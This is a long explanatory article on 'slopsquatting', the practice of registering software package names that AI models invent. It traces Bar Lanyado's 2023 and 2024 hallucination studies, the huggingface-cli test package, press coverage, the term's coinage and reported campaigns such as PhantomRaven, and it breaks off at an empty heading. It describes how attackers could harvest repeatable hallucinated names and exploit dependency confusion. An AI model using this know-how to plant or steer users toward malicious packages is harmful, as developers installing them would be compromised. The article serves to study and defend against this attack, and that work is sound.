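# Slopsquatting: how Bar Lanyado's package hallucination research was received and named

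## What Lanyado found

Slopsquatting means registering a software package under a name that AI models are likely to invent. Programmers often ask a model which package to use, and sometimes the package it recommends does not exist. Anyone who notices the invented name can publish a package under it, harmless or malicious, and wait for someone else to get the same recommendation. The security researcher Bar Lanyado described the technique in June 2023 while working at Vulcan Cyber, and tested it on a larger scale in March 2024 at Lasso Security. The word "slopsquatting" dates from April 2025.

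### Packages, registries and free names

A package is a bundle of reusable code that a developer installs by name. Few developers write everything themselves. A Python programmer who needs to fetch web pages, for example, will type `pip install requests` to install a package that other people maintain. Developers download packages from a public catalogue called a registry. Python's registry is PyPI, and JavaScript's is npm, which also serves Node.js, the system for running JavaScript outside a web browser.

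When a developer runs that command, the installer, pip, looks up the exact name in PyPI, downloads the file that the name's owner has uploaded, does the same for any other packages it needs, and installs the code on the machine. The command identifies the package only by name, and doesn't record which project the developer had in mind or where they got the name.

Installing a package can also run its code straight away. According to pip's *Secure installs*, installation by default "involves running arbitrary code from distributions". A source package may need building first, and the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* explains that the build runs code from the package's author with the user's own permissions. But installing a binary package only unpacks the files and moves them into place, according to *Use “pip install” safely*, although their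 code still runs once a program imports it. Until npm version 12, released in July 2026, `npm install` automatically ran any install scripts that a package's author had included. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that users would have to allow such scripts explicitly.

Claiming an unused package name is easy. According to npm's *Creating and publishing unscoped public packages*, a developer signs up for an account, turns on two-factor authentication and runs `npm publish`. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, notes that npm and PyPI require only an email address to start and that neither reviews a first upload. Langa (2017), in *PEP 541*, describes PyPI names as sharing "a single flat namespace", so a plain name has no prefix to identify the organisation behind it. PyPI warns on its project pages that it is a repository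 for distributing packages, "not a service for auditing them".

Registries do refuse some new names. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names, and npm rejects a name that differs from an existing one only in punctuation, so nobody can register reactnative while react-native exists. npm's *New Package Moniker rules* describes this as a measure against typosquatting, which means registering names close to real ones to catch people who mistype or misread them. Such a rule doesn't block a name that a model has made up and that looks like nothing already in the registry.

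### The 2023 study

In *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?*, Lanyado (2023) tested how often ChatGPT recommends packages that nobody has published. Lanyado took questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers post questions, on more than 40 subjects, such as parsing, web scraping and particular databases. He collected the first 100 questions on each subject, sorted them by programming language and kept only the "how to" questions. He sent these to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, through the interface that OpenAI provides for other programs, and after each answer asked for more packages that would do the same job. He then extracted the package names from the install commands in the answers and looked each one up in the package registry. If a name was missing, he tried to publish a package under that name.

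More than 40 of 201 questions about Node.js (about 20%) drew answers that named at least one unpublished package, as did more than 80 of 227 questions about Python (about 35%). Together, that is more than 120 of 428 questions, or about 28%. The answers named more than 50 unpublished npm packages and more than 100 unpublished Python packages. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, published in March 2024, Lanyado gave the total for this first study as 457 questions and the share as "almost 30%". The two counts from 2023 add up to 428, and Lanyado does not account for the other 29 questions in either post. The discrepancy makes little difference to the share, since 120 of 457 would still be about 26%.

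Each question gave the model two chances to go wrong, because a follow-up asked for more packages after its first answer. A developer who asks once and takes the first suggestion would presumably have met fewer unpublished names than these shares imply. Some of the names may also have belonged to real packages. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, and Lanyado pointed out that the model might recommend a package that had existed then but had since disappeared. The term "package hallucination", a model's recommendation of a package that does not exist, covers both invented packages and those that have disappeared.

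To demonstrate the full attack, Lanyado asked GPT-3.5 how to connect Node.js to the database ArangoDB. It recommended an npm package called arangodb, which did not exist, and Lanyado published a harmless package under that name. In a second conversation, a simulated victim asked a similar question and got the same recommendation. When the victim installed the package, its script sent the computer's hostname and the package's name and directory path to a server that stood in for the attacker's.

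This showed that the whole attack chain could work, but it involved only one name, and the same research team acted as both attacker and victim. An attack on strangers is worthwhile only if the model gives the same wrong name to different people at different times, and the 2023 study had no figures on how often that happens.

### The 2024 study

In the second study, Lanyado asked four models questions on more than 100 subjects in five programming languages (Python, Node.js, Go, .NET and Ruby). The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's Gemini Pro and Cohere's Coral. The exact number of questions is unclear, because Lanyado reports collecting 2,500 but having 47,803 left after he kept only the "how to" questions. This time he sent the questions through LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models, and kept its default prompt. That prompt tells the model to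 admit when it does not know an answer, and Lanyado expected it to make hallucinations harder to produce.

To get the missing figures on how often hallucinations repeat, Lanyado randomly picked 20 of the questions that had produced a hallucinated package on the first attempt and asked each one 100 times on each model.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 22.2% | 13.6% |
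| GPT-4 | 24.2% | 19.6% |
| Coral (Cohere) | 29.1% | 24.2% |
| Gemini Pro | 64.5% | 14% |

The first column appears to show the share of questions that drew at least one hallucinated package, and the second the share of repeat runs in which the same invented name came back. If so, a name came back between one time in seven and one time in four. That rate is based on only twenty questions. A model had already hallucinated a package in response to each of them, so the rate does not apply to questions in general. It is still relevant to an attacker, who registers a name only after seeing a model produce it and then needs to know how often it will come up again.

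Lanyado found 215 hallucinated package names that all four models had produced. Among pairs of models, Gemini and GPT-3.5 shared the most names, and Coral and GPT-4 shared the fewest. Anyone who uploaded a package under one of the 215 names could in principle have reached users of three companies' products.

Many of the other names were useless to an attacker, for reasons that vary by language. Go has no central registry. The name of a Go package is an address that points to a website or to someone's account on a code-hosting service such as GitHub. Many of the invented Go names pointed to nonexistent repositories under existing accounts, or to web domains that already had an owner, and an outsider can't upload anything to either. Microsoft's programming platform, .NET, does have a central registry, but it reserves certain prefixes, such as Microsoft, Google and AWSSDK, for their owners.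 Many of the invented .NET names began with a reserved prefix. The rates in the table therefore include names that nobody could have used in an attack. PyPI offers no comparable protection. *PEP 755* (Lev, 2024) proposes letting organisations reserve prefixes there, but it is still a draft.

All these rates are for models from 2023 and 2024. In a 2026 replication of a different study, Churilov found that five newer models hallucinated 3.6 to 5.0% of their package mentions. Lanyado's rates, by contrast, are percentages of the questions asked.

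### The huggingface-cli experiment

One experiment in the 2024 study, involving a single package name, drew the attention of the press. Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets, offers a command-line tool for working with the site. At the time, the command was `huggingface-cli`, but the package that contained it was called `huggingface_hub`. Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* gave the installation command as `pip install -U "huggingface_hub[cli]"`. No package called `huggingface-cli` existed when Lanyado came across a recommendation for it during the study.

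People can easily make this mistake without AI. Someone who has seen the command in a tutorial and finds it missing on a new computer may well try to install it under that name. The current command, `hf`, makes this less likely because Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* describes a PyPI package with the same name.

Lanyado uploaded an empty package to PyPI as huggingface-cli. *HuggingFace integration*, which appears to be the package's PyPI page, lists a 745-byte source file and no project description, so there was little to attract anyone browsing. But automated programs routinely download new packages, some to copy the registry and some to scan it for malware. To estimate how much of the traffic came from scanners, Lanyado uploaded a second package under a name nobody would look for, blabladsa123. Lanyado reported that huggingface-cli had more than 30,000 "authentic" downloads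 in three months, or over 300 a day. The post gives no count for blabladsa123, so readers cannot check how much of the traffic Lanyado attributed to scanners or how the correction worked.

Lanyado then searched GitHub and found several large companies that used the package in their code or recommended it. He gave the example of a research repository from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Its README, the introductory file shown to visitors, included instructions to install huggingface-cli. If the package had been malicious, anyone who followed those instructions would have installed malware.

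The README is firmer evidence than the download count, because it shows people at a named company passing on the wrong package name. A PyPI download count is weak evidence of what people do. PyPI logs each download, and the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* lists the log's useful fields: the time, project, version, installing program and Python version. None of these identifies who or what ran the install, or could show that an AI model had suggested it. The guide also calls the counts "highly inaccurate". Copies that pip keeps on a user's machine lower them, scripts can inflate them, and mirrors (duplicates of the registry run by other organisations) can push them either way.

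The download count for an obscure package is probably too high. The *FAQs* of PyPI Stats, a website that publishes figures from the download log, suggest that mirrors inflate the counts of less common packages. The site filters out the mirrors it recognises, but it can't easily separate out downloads by build tools, which assemble and test software automatically and often install everything afresh on each run. One person's mistake in adding `huggingface-cli` to a project's setup file could therefore lead to a great many downloads.

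The second package was a sensible precaution against some of this. In *Outstanding questions for PEP 541*, a message to a Python packaging mailing list, Barker (2017) had proposed uploading dummy packages that do nothing and treating their downloads as the baseline for a package that nobody uses. Filtering by installer would not be enough, according to the same thread, because some mirrors fetch their copies with pip and so look like ordinary users in the log. But a dummy captures only the traffic that reaches every package regardless of its name. Build tools that repeat a faulty setup file request huggingface-cli by name, as do people who copy a line from a README or guess the package from the command. Even a perfect correction for the baseline would leave those downloads in the 30,000.

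Some of those downloads may well have begun with a chatbot's answer, since the models did recommend the name and developers were already asking them for packages. But neither the download count nor the GitHub search shows which ones did. The line in the Alibaba README could also have come from a model, or its author could have guessed the obvious name.

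## How the press and industry took it up, and where the name came from

Lanyado's finding made the news three times: in June 2023, in spring 2024 and, under the name slopsquatting, in April 2025. Each time, some outlets reported that the attack was already happening, when researchers had only shown that it was possible.

### June 2023: the first warning

Lanyado's first post appeared on 6 June 2023, and SiliconANGLE's *New report warns of cybersecurity risks in generative AI technology* (2023) followed the same morning. SC Media, a news site for security professionals, ran a similar account, as did TechNewsWorld's *AI ‘Hallucinations’ Can Become an Enterprise Security Nightmare* and iTnews' *ChatGPT can help software supply-chain attackers*. All four mostly relayed Vulcan Cyber's warning, and none reported putting Lanyado's questions to ChatGPT again. Only iTnews printed the counts for Node.js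 and Python, so readers of the other three learned that ChatGPT invented packages but not how often. iTnews credited the work to Ortal Keizman and Yair Divinsky, whom Lanyado had listed as contributors, and left out Lanyado.

Security Boulevard's *ChatGPT Spreads Malicious Packages in AI Package Hallucination Attack* (2023) described a proof of concept under a headline that suggested a live attack. Lanyado's package was harmless, and its only victim was simulated.

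TechNewsWorld published the fullest account, with comments from seven outsiders. Six worked for companies that sell security or IT management products, including Endor Labs, Checkmarx, Chainguard and Tanium, and the seventh, Daniel Kennedy, was an analyst at 451 Research. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, argued that the only real long-term protection was to verify developers' identities and get open-source code from a trusted source or vendor. Lorenc had a commercial interest in that answer, because Chainguard sells software supply chain security.

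In the same article, Henrik Plate of Endor Labs pointed out that malicious packages whose code ChatGPT had helped write had already turned up on PyPI and npm. That is a different problem from an attacker registering a package name that ChatGPT has invented, and nobody in the article gave an example of an attacker doing so.

Lanyado was more careful, telling SC Media that similar techniques "could be used in the wild" and that he found it reassuring that AI companies were working hard to reduce hallucinations.

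### Spring 2024: huggingface-cli

Lanyado ran the second study partly to find out whether the model makers had dealt with the problem, according to ITPro's *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages*. But much of the coverage focused on the empty package he had uploaded to PyPI as huggingface-cli and how many times it had been downloaded.

SecurityWeek's *AI Hallucinated Packages Fool Unsuspecting Developers* reported over 30,000 downloads and attributed them to AI recommendations. ITPro also reported 30,000 and treated the number as a measure of how much developers relied on language models. Neither outlet mentioned that people might have guessed the name from the command, or that build tools might have requested the package repeatedly.

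The Batch, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, was more cautious. Its article, *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, cites a report in The Register, a technology news site, and reports more than 15,000 downloads between December 2023 and March 2024. That is about half the figure in Lanyado's post, and the article doesn't mention the higher number. It also calls the cause of the downloads unclear, suggesting generated code, mistaken advice on bulletin boards or user error. This is the better reading of the evidence whichever count is right, because PyPI's log doesn't record why anyone installed a package.

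Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, wrote a short, neutral summary of Lanyado's post. He repeated the 30,000 figure but dated the package's upload to January 2024, not December 2023.

The Batch also reported that Hugging Face itself had called the nonexistent package in one of its own projects, and removed the call after Lanyado got in touch. The maintainers of GraphTranslator, the Alibaba repository, removed their reference too. If even the company that made the tool got the package's name wrong, other people could easily have done so without a chatbot. (Its developers may of course have used one.)

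The name huggingface-cli also confused people who wrote about it. The Batch mistook the command for a package, and Willison gave the correct package as "huggingface[cli]" instead of "huggingface_hub[cli]".

The accounts also differ on how many questions Lanyado asked, and his own post is unclear on this. ITPro and Willison gave 2,500, SecurityWeek over 40,000 and The Batch roughly 47,000. More important for judging the risk, The Batch reported that among the prompts that drew a hallucinated package, only 2.9% of those about Go and 21.2% of those about .NET were exploitable. SecurityWeek and ITPro gave the overall hallucination rates without that qualification.

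ITPro's headline said hackers were already using the technique, but the line beneath it said only that they "could", and most of the article described a possible attack. In one sentence, ITPro attributed to the research a warning that attackers were picking up on the trend, but the article named no attacker or malicious package. The Batch reported that nobody was known to have used the method in an attack.

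Security companies mostly repeated the warning, but Trend Micro's *The Mirage of AI Programming* examined its own example, a package that ChatGPT had apparently made up for someone learning JavaScript. It concluded that the evidence pointed to unintended data poisoning, in which bad material gets into a model's training data by accident. A model can therefore recommend a nonexistent package because it learned someone else's mistake, as may have happened with huggingface-cli.

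### April 2025: the name

The attack had no name of its own until 2025. Vulcan Cyber had called it "AI package hallucination", which also describes the model's mistake. There was still no single word for it in January 2025, when *Importing Phantoms* (2025) used an invented password-hashing package, securehashlib, as its example.

The word came out of a conversation between Andrew Nesbitt and Seth Larson. Nesbitt runs Ecosyste.ms, which collects data on open-source packages, and Larson is the security developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation, the nonprofit behind PyPI. By Nesbitt's account, they were talking in April 2025 about registries' 404 logs. When someone tries to install a package that doesn't exist, the registry returns a 404 "not found" error and can log the requested name. These logs would show which nonexistent packages people were trying to install, and so which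 invented names were most worth registering. Nesbitt said the practice needed a good name, Larson suggested "slopsquatting", and Nesbitt posted it on Mastodon.

In his original post, which Willison quoted on 12 April, Nesbitt called slopsquatting "the AI brother of typosquatting" and credited Larson with the name. The credit therefore doesn't rest only on Nesbitt's later memory, although both accounts are his. MadS&P's *Informal discussion on 'slopsquatting' and package hallucination attacks* (2025) explains that the word combines "typosquatting" with "AI slop", a term for low-quality AI output. By September 2025, when that seminar took place, computer scientists at the University of Wisconsin were using the word too.

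The logs that prompted the conversation would also be better evidence than a download count, because they would show how many people had asked for a name before anyone published a package under it. They would still not show whether an AI model had suggested the name. Nesbitt has since heard the logs described as "toxic waste", because an attacker who got hold of them would have a list of names to register.

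Socket, which sells tools that scan packages for malware, was the first security company to take up the word. On 8 April it published *The Rise of Slopsquatting* (Gooding, 2025), which explained the word, crediting it to Larson and its spread to Nesbitt. If Nesbitt's dating is right, the conversation, the Mastodon post and Socket's article all fell within about a week. The article also linked the word to the results of *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), a large academic study of package hallucinations. It closes by recommending Socket's own scanner, GitHub app and browser extension.

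Much of the later coverage followed the same outline. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Hallucinations Create “Slopsquatting” Supply Chain Threat* credited Socket for its account of how the term was coined, quoted the company's argument at length and ended with its advice. Help Net Security's *Package hallucination* also credited Larson, but went directly to the study and quoted one of its authors, Murtuza Jadliwala. Trend Micro adopted the term in a technical paper, *Slopsquatting*. ITPro returned to the subject under the new name in *‘Slopsquatting’ is a new risk for vibe coding developers*. Nesbitt took the word's Wikipedia entry as a sign that it had reached the mainstream.

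Coverage at this point largely left Lanyado out. Gooding and Infosecurity Magazine did not mention him, and Help Net Security referred only to "a number of researchers" who had noticed the problem earlier. TechRadar's *Mitigating the risks of package hallucination and 'slopsquatting'* dated the first warnings to 2024, a year after Lanyado's, and implied that the threat already had its name then. A reader who first met the subject in April 2025 could easily have thought both the word and the attack were new. Nesbitt's later account does credit Lanyado with documenting the attack in 2023.

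### The study behind the numbers

The figures in the new coverage came from a study that was almost a year old. In *Package Hallucinations*, a shorter article about the work, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) explain that they began the study in February 2024 and first published it that June. The study appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium, an academic conference, in August 2025, where it won a Distinguished Paper Award.

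The researchers tested 16 models, chosen mainly from a January 2024 ranking of coding ability. Three were commercial models from OpenAI, and the other 13 were open models that anyone can download and run, such as CodeLlama, DeepSeek and Mistral. About half of the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from the descriptions of heavily downloaded packages. The models produced 576,000 samples of code in Python and JavaScript.

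It can be hard to tell which packages a program needs, because the name it uses to import code can differ from the name of the package containing that code. Spracklen and colleagues therefore collected package names in three ways. They took names from any install commands the model had written, which appeared in only 7% of the output. They also gave the code back to the model and asked which packages the code required, and they asked the model which packages would suit the original task. They then checked every name against lists of the packages on PyPI and npm from 10 January 2024.

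The 16 models produced 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445, or 19.7%, did not exist. Without repeats, there were 205,474 invented names. The rate was 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest, at 3.59%. The overall rate mostly reflects the open models, since they made up 13 of the 16. People using ChatGPT at the time would have seen far fewer invented names.

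Some reports misstated these results. The 19.7% figure is a share of package names, but the headline of The Decoder's *Slopsquatting* referred to one in five code snippets, and Slashdot's *AI Hallucinations Lead To a New Cyber Threat* described almost 20% of code samples. Help Net Security listed Anthropic's Claude among the models tested, but the paper's list has no Anthropic model.

The same distinction matters when comparing the study with Lanyado's. Spracklen and colleagues note that his rates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were four to six times as high as theirs. (They swap his two figures, but the range is about the same either way.) But his rates appear to be the share of questions that produced an invented package, while theirs are the share of package names that were invented. If each answer recommends four packages, and each package has an independent 5% chance of being invented, about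 19% of answers will contain at least one invented name. The difference in counting could therefore explain much of the gap.

The most quoted figure after the 19.7% is how often models repeat an invented package name. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had already produced a hallucinated package and ran each one ten more times. The same invented name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. The names that come back every time are valuable to an attacker, who can find them with a few repeat runs.

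This is better evidence of repetition than Lanyado's test, which used only 20 questions, but it covers only Python and four of the models. The researchers also repeated each prompt word for word, but two developers with the same problem will rarely word it the same way. 81% of the invented names each came from only one model, so most would reach only the users of the model that invented them.

The study also did not test whether people install what a model recommends. As Gooding noted, the researchers chose not to register any of the invented names. Spracklen and colleagues cited Lanyado's experiment as evidence that developers would download such a package. The new coverage had much better figures on what models recommend, but its only evidence of what developers do still came from Lanyado's huggingface-cli package.

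These results all come from models from early 2024 or before, which Spracklen and colleagues already called dated in June 2025. The five newer models in Churilov's 2026 replication hallucinated packages at rates close to the 2024 figure for commercial models. Some models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, including very small open ones, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended did not exist.

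### Possible attacks reported as real ones

Gooding wrote in Socket's article that attackers were "catching on", but named no attacker, package or victim. Other writers were just as definite. Abdullahi (2025) wrote in TechRepublic's *Developers Beware* that attackers "are exploiting" AI models' tendency to invent packages. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Slopsquatting* (2025) that attackers upload packages under the invented names, "laced with malware, of course". TechRadar's headline, *"Slopsquatting" attacks are using AI-hallucinated names resembling popular libraries to spread malware*, described the attacks as already happening, but the summary below it said only that criminals "can" use the names. The business magazine Raconteur, however, called the attack "theoretical".

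Two public catalogues of AI risks were cautious about whether slopsquatting had caused harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that sorts news stories into incidents, where AI has caused harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. Despite its title, the OECD's *AI Hallucinations Exploited to Spread Malware* (2025) classes slopsquatting as a hazard, on the grounds that there were no confirmed incidents.

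The other catalogue is *ATLAS* (2020), the American nonprofit MITRE's regularly updated database of attacks on AI systems. Its category for the technique, *Publish Hallucinated Entities*, is broader and covers creating a real version of something a model has invented, whether a package, a website or an email address. ATLAS includes Lanyado's work as a case study, which MITRE describes as an exercise, not an incident.

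MITRE's case study merges Lanyado's two projects into one attack, which begins with questions to ChatGPT and uses huggingface-cli as its example. MITRE reports that the researchers uploaded the empty package, and describes harm to users as a possible result. It lists the 30,000 downloads under the step in which a chatbot's user installs the package, although nobody knows how many of those downloads followed a chatbot's recommendation.

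## What the word covers, and whether reported attacks fit it

By late 2025, security companies were using the word "slopsquatting" for live campaigns as well as experiments. The word fits a campaign only if a model tends to produce the package name and someone registered the name for that reason.

Anyone can check whether a model produces a name by repeatedly asking it for a package that does the relevant task. The check works best on a model trained before the package appeared, because a newer one may have learned the name from the package itself or from news about it. It is much harder to establish why someone registered the name. Churilov found that within six months people had registered about 1% of the names invented by the models he tested, but he drew no conclusions about their intent because researchers and defenders reserve names too.

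Lanyado's huggingface-cli meets both conditions, even though the package was empty.

### Typosquatting and dependency confusion

Slopsquatting resembles two older attacks that also depend on a package's name. They differ in who makes the error, how the attacker learns the name and what a defender can detect.

| Attack | Who makes the error | How the attacker learns the name | What a defender can look for |
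|---|---|---|---|
| Typosquatting | A person who mistypes or misreads a name | By altering the name of a real package | New names that closely resemble existing ones |
| Dependency confusion | An installer that picks a public package over a private one | From leaked files that list a company's private packages | Public packages with the same names as the company's own |
| Slopsquatting | A model that recommends a nonexistent package | By asking models for recommendations | New packages under names that models already invent |

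Electorn was a typical typosquat, a malicious npm package that imitated electron, a framework for building desktop applications. Duo's *Keeping Dependencies Straight in the Software Supply Chain* gives electorn as an example of an attack that relies on human error.

Dependency confusion works even if everyone types the right name. Many companies keep their own packages in a private registry and set up their installers to search both that registry and a public one. In Nesbitt's example, a company has a private package called acme-utils at version 1.2.0, and an attacker publishes another acme-utils on npm as version 99.0.0. If the company's installer picks the higher version, it fetches the attacker's package. Python's pip does this when a user adds a second registry with `--extra-index-url`, as Willison (2021) pointed out.

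The security researcher Alex Birsan made the technique public in February 2021. According to Duo, he and another researcher, Justin Gardner, were reading a package.json file from an internal PayPal application. The file listed the packages the application needed, and some of the names did not exist on npm, so they probably belonged to private packages. Birsan published packages under those names, and each one sent back basic details of any machine that installed it. He found the names of other companies' private packages in forum posts and, most often, in JavaScript files that the companies had made public.

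Birsan got into the networks of more than 35 companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Tesla. All of them had given permission, and he earned $130,000 in bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of security flaws. Microsoft, which paid him $40,000, blamed a design flaw in package managers (the programs that install packages) and said that only reconfiguring them would fix it. Birsan told BleepingComputer that the attack differed from typosquatting because it did not necessarily need "any sort of manual input from the victim".

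Attackers have since used dependency confusion outside research. Microsoft's *33 malicious npm packages abuse dependency confusion profile developer environments* (2026) describes an active attack from late May 2026. The attacker chose npm scopes (prefixes such as `@babel/` that group an organisation's packages) that matched real companies' internal names. The match is good evidence that this was dependency confusion, and the companies can check it against their own lists. The equivalent evidence for slopsquatting would be a record of a model producing the package name.

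### Whether typosquatting filters catch invented names

In his 2023 post, Lanyado argued that package hallucinations would let attackers avoid typosquatting and masquerading (posing as a known package), techniques he called "suspicious and already detectable". On this view, an invented name arouses less suspicion because there is no real package to compare it with.

Many invented names do closely resemble real ones, however. Churilov found 104 names that all five of his 2026 models invented, and 54 of them differed from the name of a registered package by a single added, missing or changed character. Those 54 made up 1,571 of the models' 2,699 mentions of names from the set. Nesbitt points to a similar result in the study by Spracklen and colleagues, where 38% of the invented names resembled real ones. A filter that compares new names with existing ones could flag many of these.

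It is hard to decide what to do about a flagged name, because PyPI has about 857,000 registered names and npm about 4.2 million, so many legitimate new packages must also be one edit away from an existing name. Churilov dropped a looser threshold of two edits because it matched 81 of the 104 names, too many to be informative. He also compared the names with every registered package, however obscure, and a filter that protects only popular packages would flag fewer.

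The 104 names are also a small part of the 2,282 that his models invented, and names that five models agree on may not be typical. Even in this group, 46 names were neither one edit from a registered package nor in an organisation's scope. Lanyado's `huggingface-cli` is three letters away from `huggingface_hub`. The claim therefore holds for some invented names but was too broad.

The overlap also makes the label harder to apply. When someone registers a name one edit away from a real package's, the name alone isn't enough to tell whether they were hoping people would mistype the real one or had seen a model invent the name.

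### When a model repeats a company's private package name

In December 2025, Nesbitt argued that slopsquatting and dependency confusion could combine into something worse than either. Birsan had to hunt for each company's private package names, which takes time. But AI developers train models on huge collections of code from the internet, including code that companies have exposed by accident, so a model may recommend a private package name from its training data. An outsider who looks the name up on npm will find no such package, just as with a hallucinated name.

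An attacker could register such names in bulk without knowing which companies, if any, use them. Some would be real internal names, and the model might then recommend them to developers at the companies that use them. Nesbitt adds that some companies train models on their own code for internal use. Those models learn the private names by design, and could output them to outsiders who gained access.

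To illustrate the risk, Nesbitt asked a model to imagine being a new developer at the payments company Stripe and to give example commands. Its answer included packages called payments-core and auth-utils. Nesbitt treats both names as inventions and does not show that Stripe uses either, so the example shows a model making up plausible internal names rather than leaking real ones. He calls the combined attack "speculative" and says he has seen no documented case.

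If the attack works, the model would probably be useful mainly for finding the names. A company whose installer is set to install public packages over private ones is already exposed, because an ordinary build will fetch the attacker's copy even if nobody consults a model. If the installer always tries the private registry first, a developer who follows the model's recommendation will get the company's own package. The recommendation matters mostly when a developer works outside the company's usual setup, for example on a new machine not yet connected to the private registry.

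### PhantomRaven

Koi Security (2025), a company that sells tools for detecting malicious software, reported 126 malicious npm packages in October 2025 and named the campaign PhantomRaven. Each package contained only a program that printed "Hello, world!", but it listed a second package at a web address the packages' author controlled. During installation, npm fetched that second package and ran its script, which collected email addresses, details of the machine and information about the automated systems that build and test software.

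Koi counted more than 86,000 downloads, which it also called installs, but the count has the same weaknesses as the one for huggingface-cli.

Koi called the names slopsquatting and gave three examples. One was unused-imports, which resembles a real package called eslint-plugin-unused-imports. Koi argued that such names were "close enough to legitimate packages that an AI might suggest them". It published no prompts, named no model that had produced any of the 126 names and did not report testing one. It also wrote that victims had installed the packages "based on AI recommendations". Its evidence was that other packages depended on them, which does not show whether an AI suggested them.

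Human error is a simpler explanation for Koi's examples. All three are names of real plugins without their standard prefix. ESLint, which checks JavaScript code for mistakes, and Babel, which converts it for older browsers, have long let users omit that prefix in configuration files. A developer who has written `unused-imports` in one of these files could easily try to install the plugin under that name. A model trained on many such files might well make the same mistake, but Koi did not check whether models do.

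Other names on Koi's list look even less like a model's recommendations. For example, pensions-portals-fe and @gitlab-test/npm-v10 look more like the names of internal projects. Sonatype's *PhantomRaven* (2025) lists 83 more packages and describes them as brandjacking, or trading on the names of organisations such as Adobe and Airbnb. One of the 83, some-other-config-you-use, looks like placeholder text that someone might copy from instructions. Another, petstore-integration-test, had a version numbered 99.0.0. A very high number helps in dependency confusion, where the installer may pick the higher version, but would do little to attract someone following a chatbot's advice.

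In *The Return of PhantomRaven*, written for the security company Endor Labs, Misal and Raj (2026) identified another 88 packages published between November 2025 and February 2026. They too called the names slopsquatting, but described it as choosing unclaimed names that real projects might plausibly use. That description doesn't mention language models, so it would also cover many typosquats and most dependency confusion.

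Several of the 88 matched packages in the `@graphql-codegen/` scope with the scope removed, such as typescript-react-query. Misal and Raj wrote that the packages' author was betting on a human error, that developers would type the name without the prefix. They also listed names in a scope that imitated the private packages of the company Storylane, which is closer to Birsan's technique. Like Koi, they reported no test of what models recommend.

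The campaign's purpose was also disputed. On 11 March 2026, the day after publication, Misal and Raj added that a security researcher known in the community had allegedly made the packages. By 17 March the packages' author had contacted them and denied any malicious intent, saying the data was meant to show organisations that their build systems were vulnerable and to support private warnings or bug bounty claims. One of the account names Koi had listed, jpdhackerone11, fits this explanation, since HackerOne runs bug bounty programmes.

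Misal and Raj had several objections to calling this research:

- The packages collected far more information than the author needed to show that someone had installed them.
- The collecting code sat on the author's own server, so the author could change it at any time without publishing a new version on npm.
- Nothing in the packages told affected users that they were part of an experiment.
- The author kept changing account names and email addresses.

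They nevertheless softened their article's language after the exchange, partly because the author had removed the data-collecting code. They also noted that no secrets or credentials appeared to have been taken, whereas Koi had described the campaign as "actively stealing" npm tokens and GitHub credentials. Birsan's packages had collected less, and he had the companies' permission.

If the author wanted bug bounties, names that companies' build systems already request would have been especially useful, which may explain why so many of the package names looked internal. But Misal and Raj do not report the author explaining how the names were chosen. PhantomRaven was a real campaign on strangers' machines, whatever its purpose, but the published evidence does not show that it was slopsquatting.

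### The August 2026 npm campaign

The label fits a larger campaign from August 2026 even less well. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* describes many packages that appeared within 48 hours. They downloaded programs that could take control of Windows, macOS and Linux machines. The malware became known as WEL1DROPPER, after a web domain it used.

Despite the headline, OpenSourceMalware was unsure where the names came from, writing that the packages appeared to use "AI slop squatted, or randomly generated typo-squatting package names". These are three different explanations, because a randomly generated name is useful for slopsquatting only if models happen to produce it too, and for typosquatting only if it resembles a real package's name. OpenSourceMalware offered no evidence that a model had recommended any of the packages.

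Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) covers the same campaign under another name and does not mention AI hallucinations. Sonatype counted 846 affected components, found that many of the names combined "bigops" or "bnpl" with other words, as in bigops-api and dolyame-boxy-desktop-bnpl-card-gallery, and inferred that the attacker had automated part of the work. ThaiCERT's *Over 800 Malicious npm Packages Found Distributing Cross-Platform Malware* (2026) called the names typosquatting and said they resembled widely used packages, though the resemblance is hard to see in either of those examples.

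ThaiCERT also reported that the attackers had used AI to write the package descriptions. This may have reinforced the slopsquatting label, but it is a different use of AI. An attacker can use a model to write a package's description, code or even its name without any model recommending that package to a developer.

Dependency confusion is at least as plausible. "BNPL" is short for "buy now, pay later", and Dolyame is a Russian service of that kind. OpenSourceMalware found the addresses of Russian financial companies inside the malware. Sonatype noticed that many packages had version numbers beginning with 35, high enough to take precedence over most internal packages. An attacker trying to get into a Russian payments company might choose names and numbers like these, although neither Sonatype nor OpenSourceMalware drew that conclusion.

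Koi had reported a slopsquatting attack nine months before July 2026, so it would have been wrong to say that month that nobody had reported one. But neither Koi nor Endor Labs had shown that a model produced the names, let alone that the author chose them for that reason, and the August reports did not show this for WEL1DROPPER either. The closest match is one npm package in Churilov's data. Someone registered it with malware after at least one of the models he tested had invented its name, and npm later removed it. It is not known whether the attacker got the name from a model.

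### HalluSquatting

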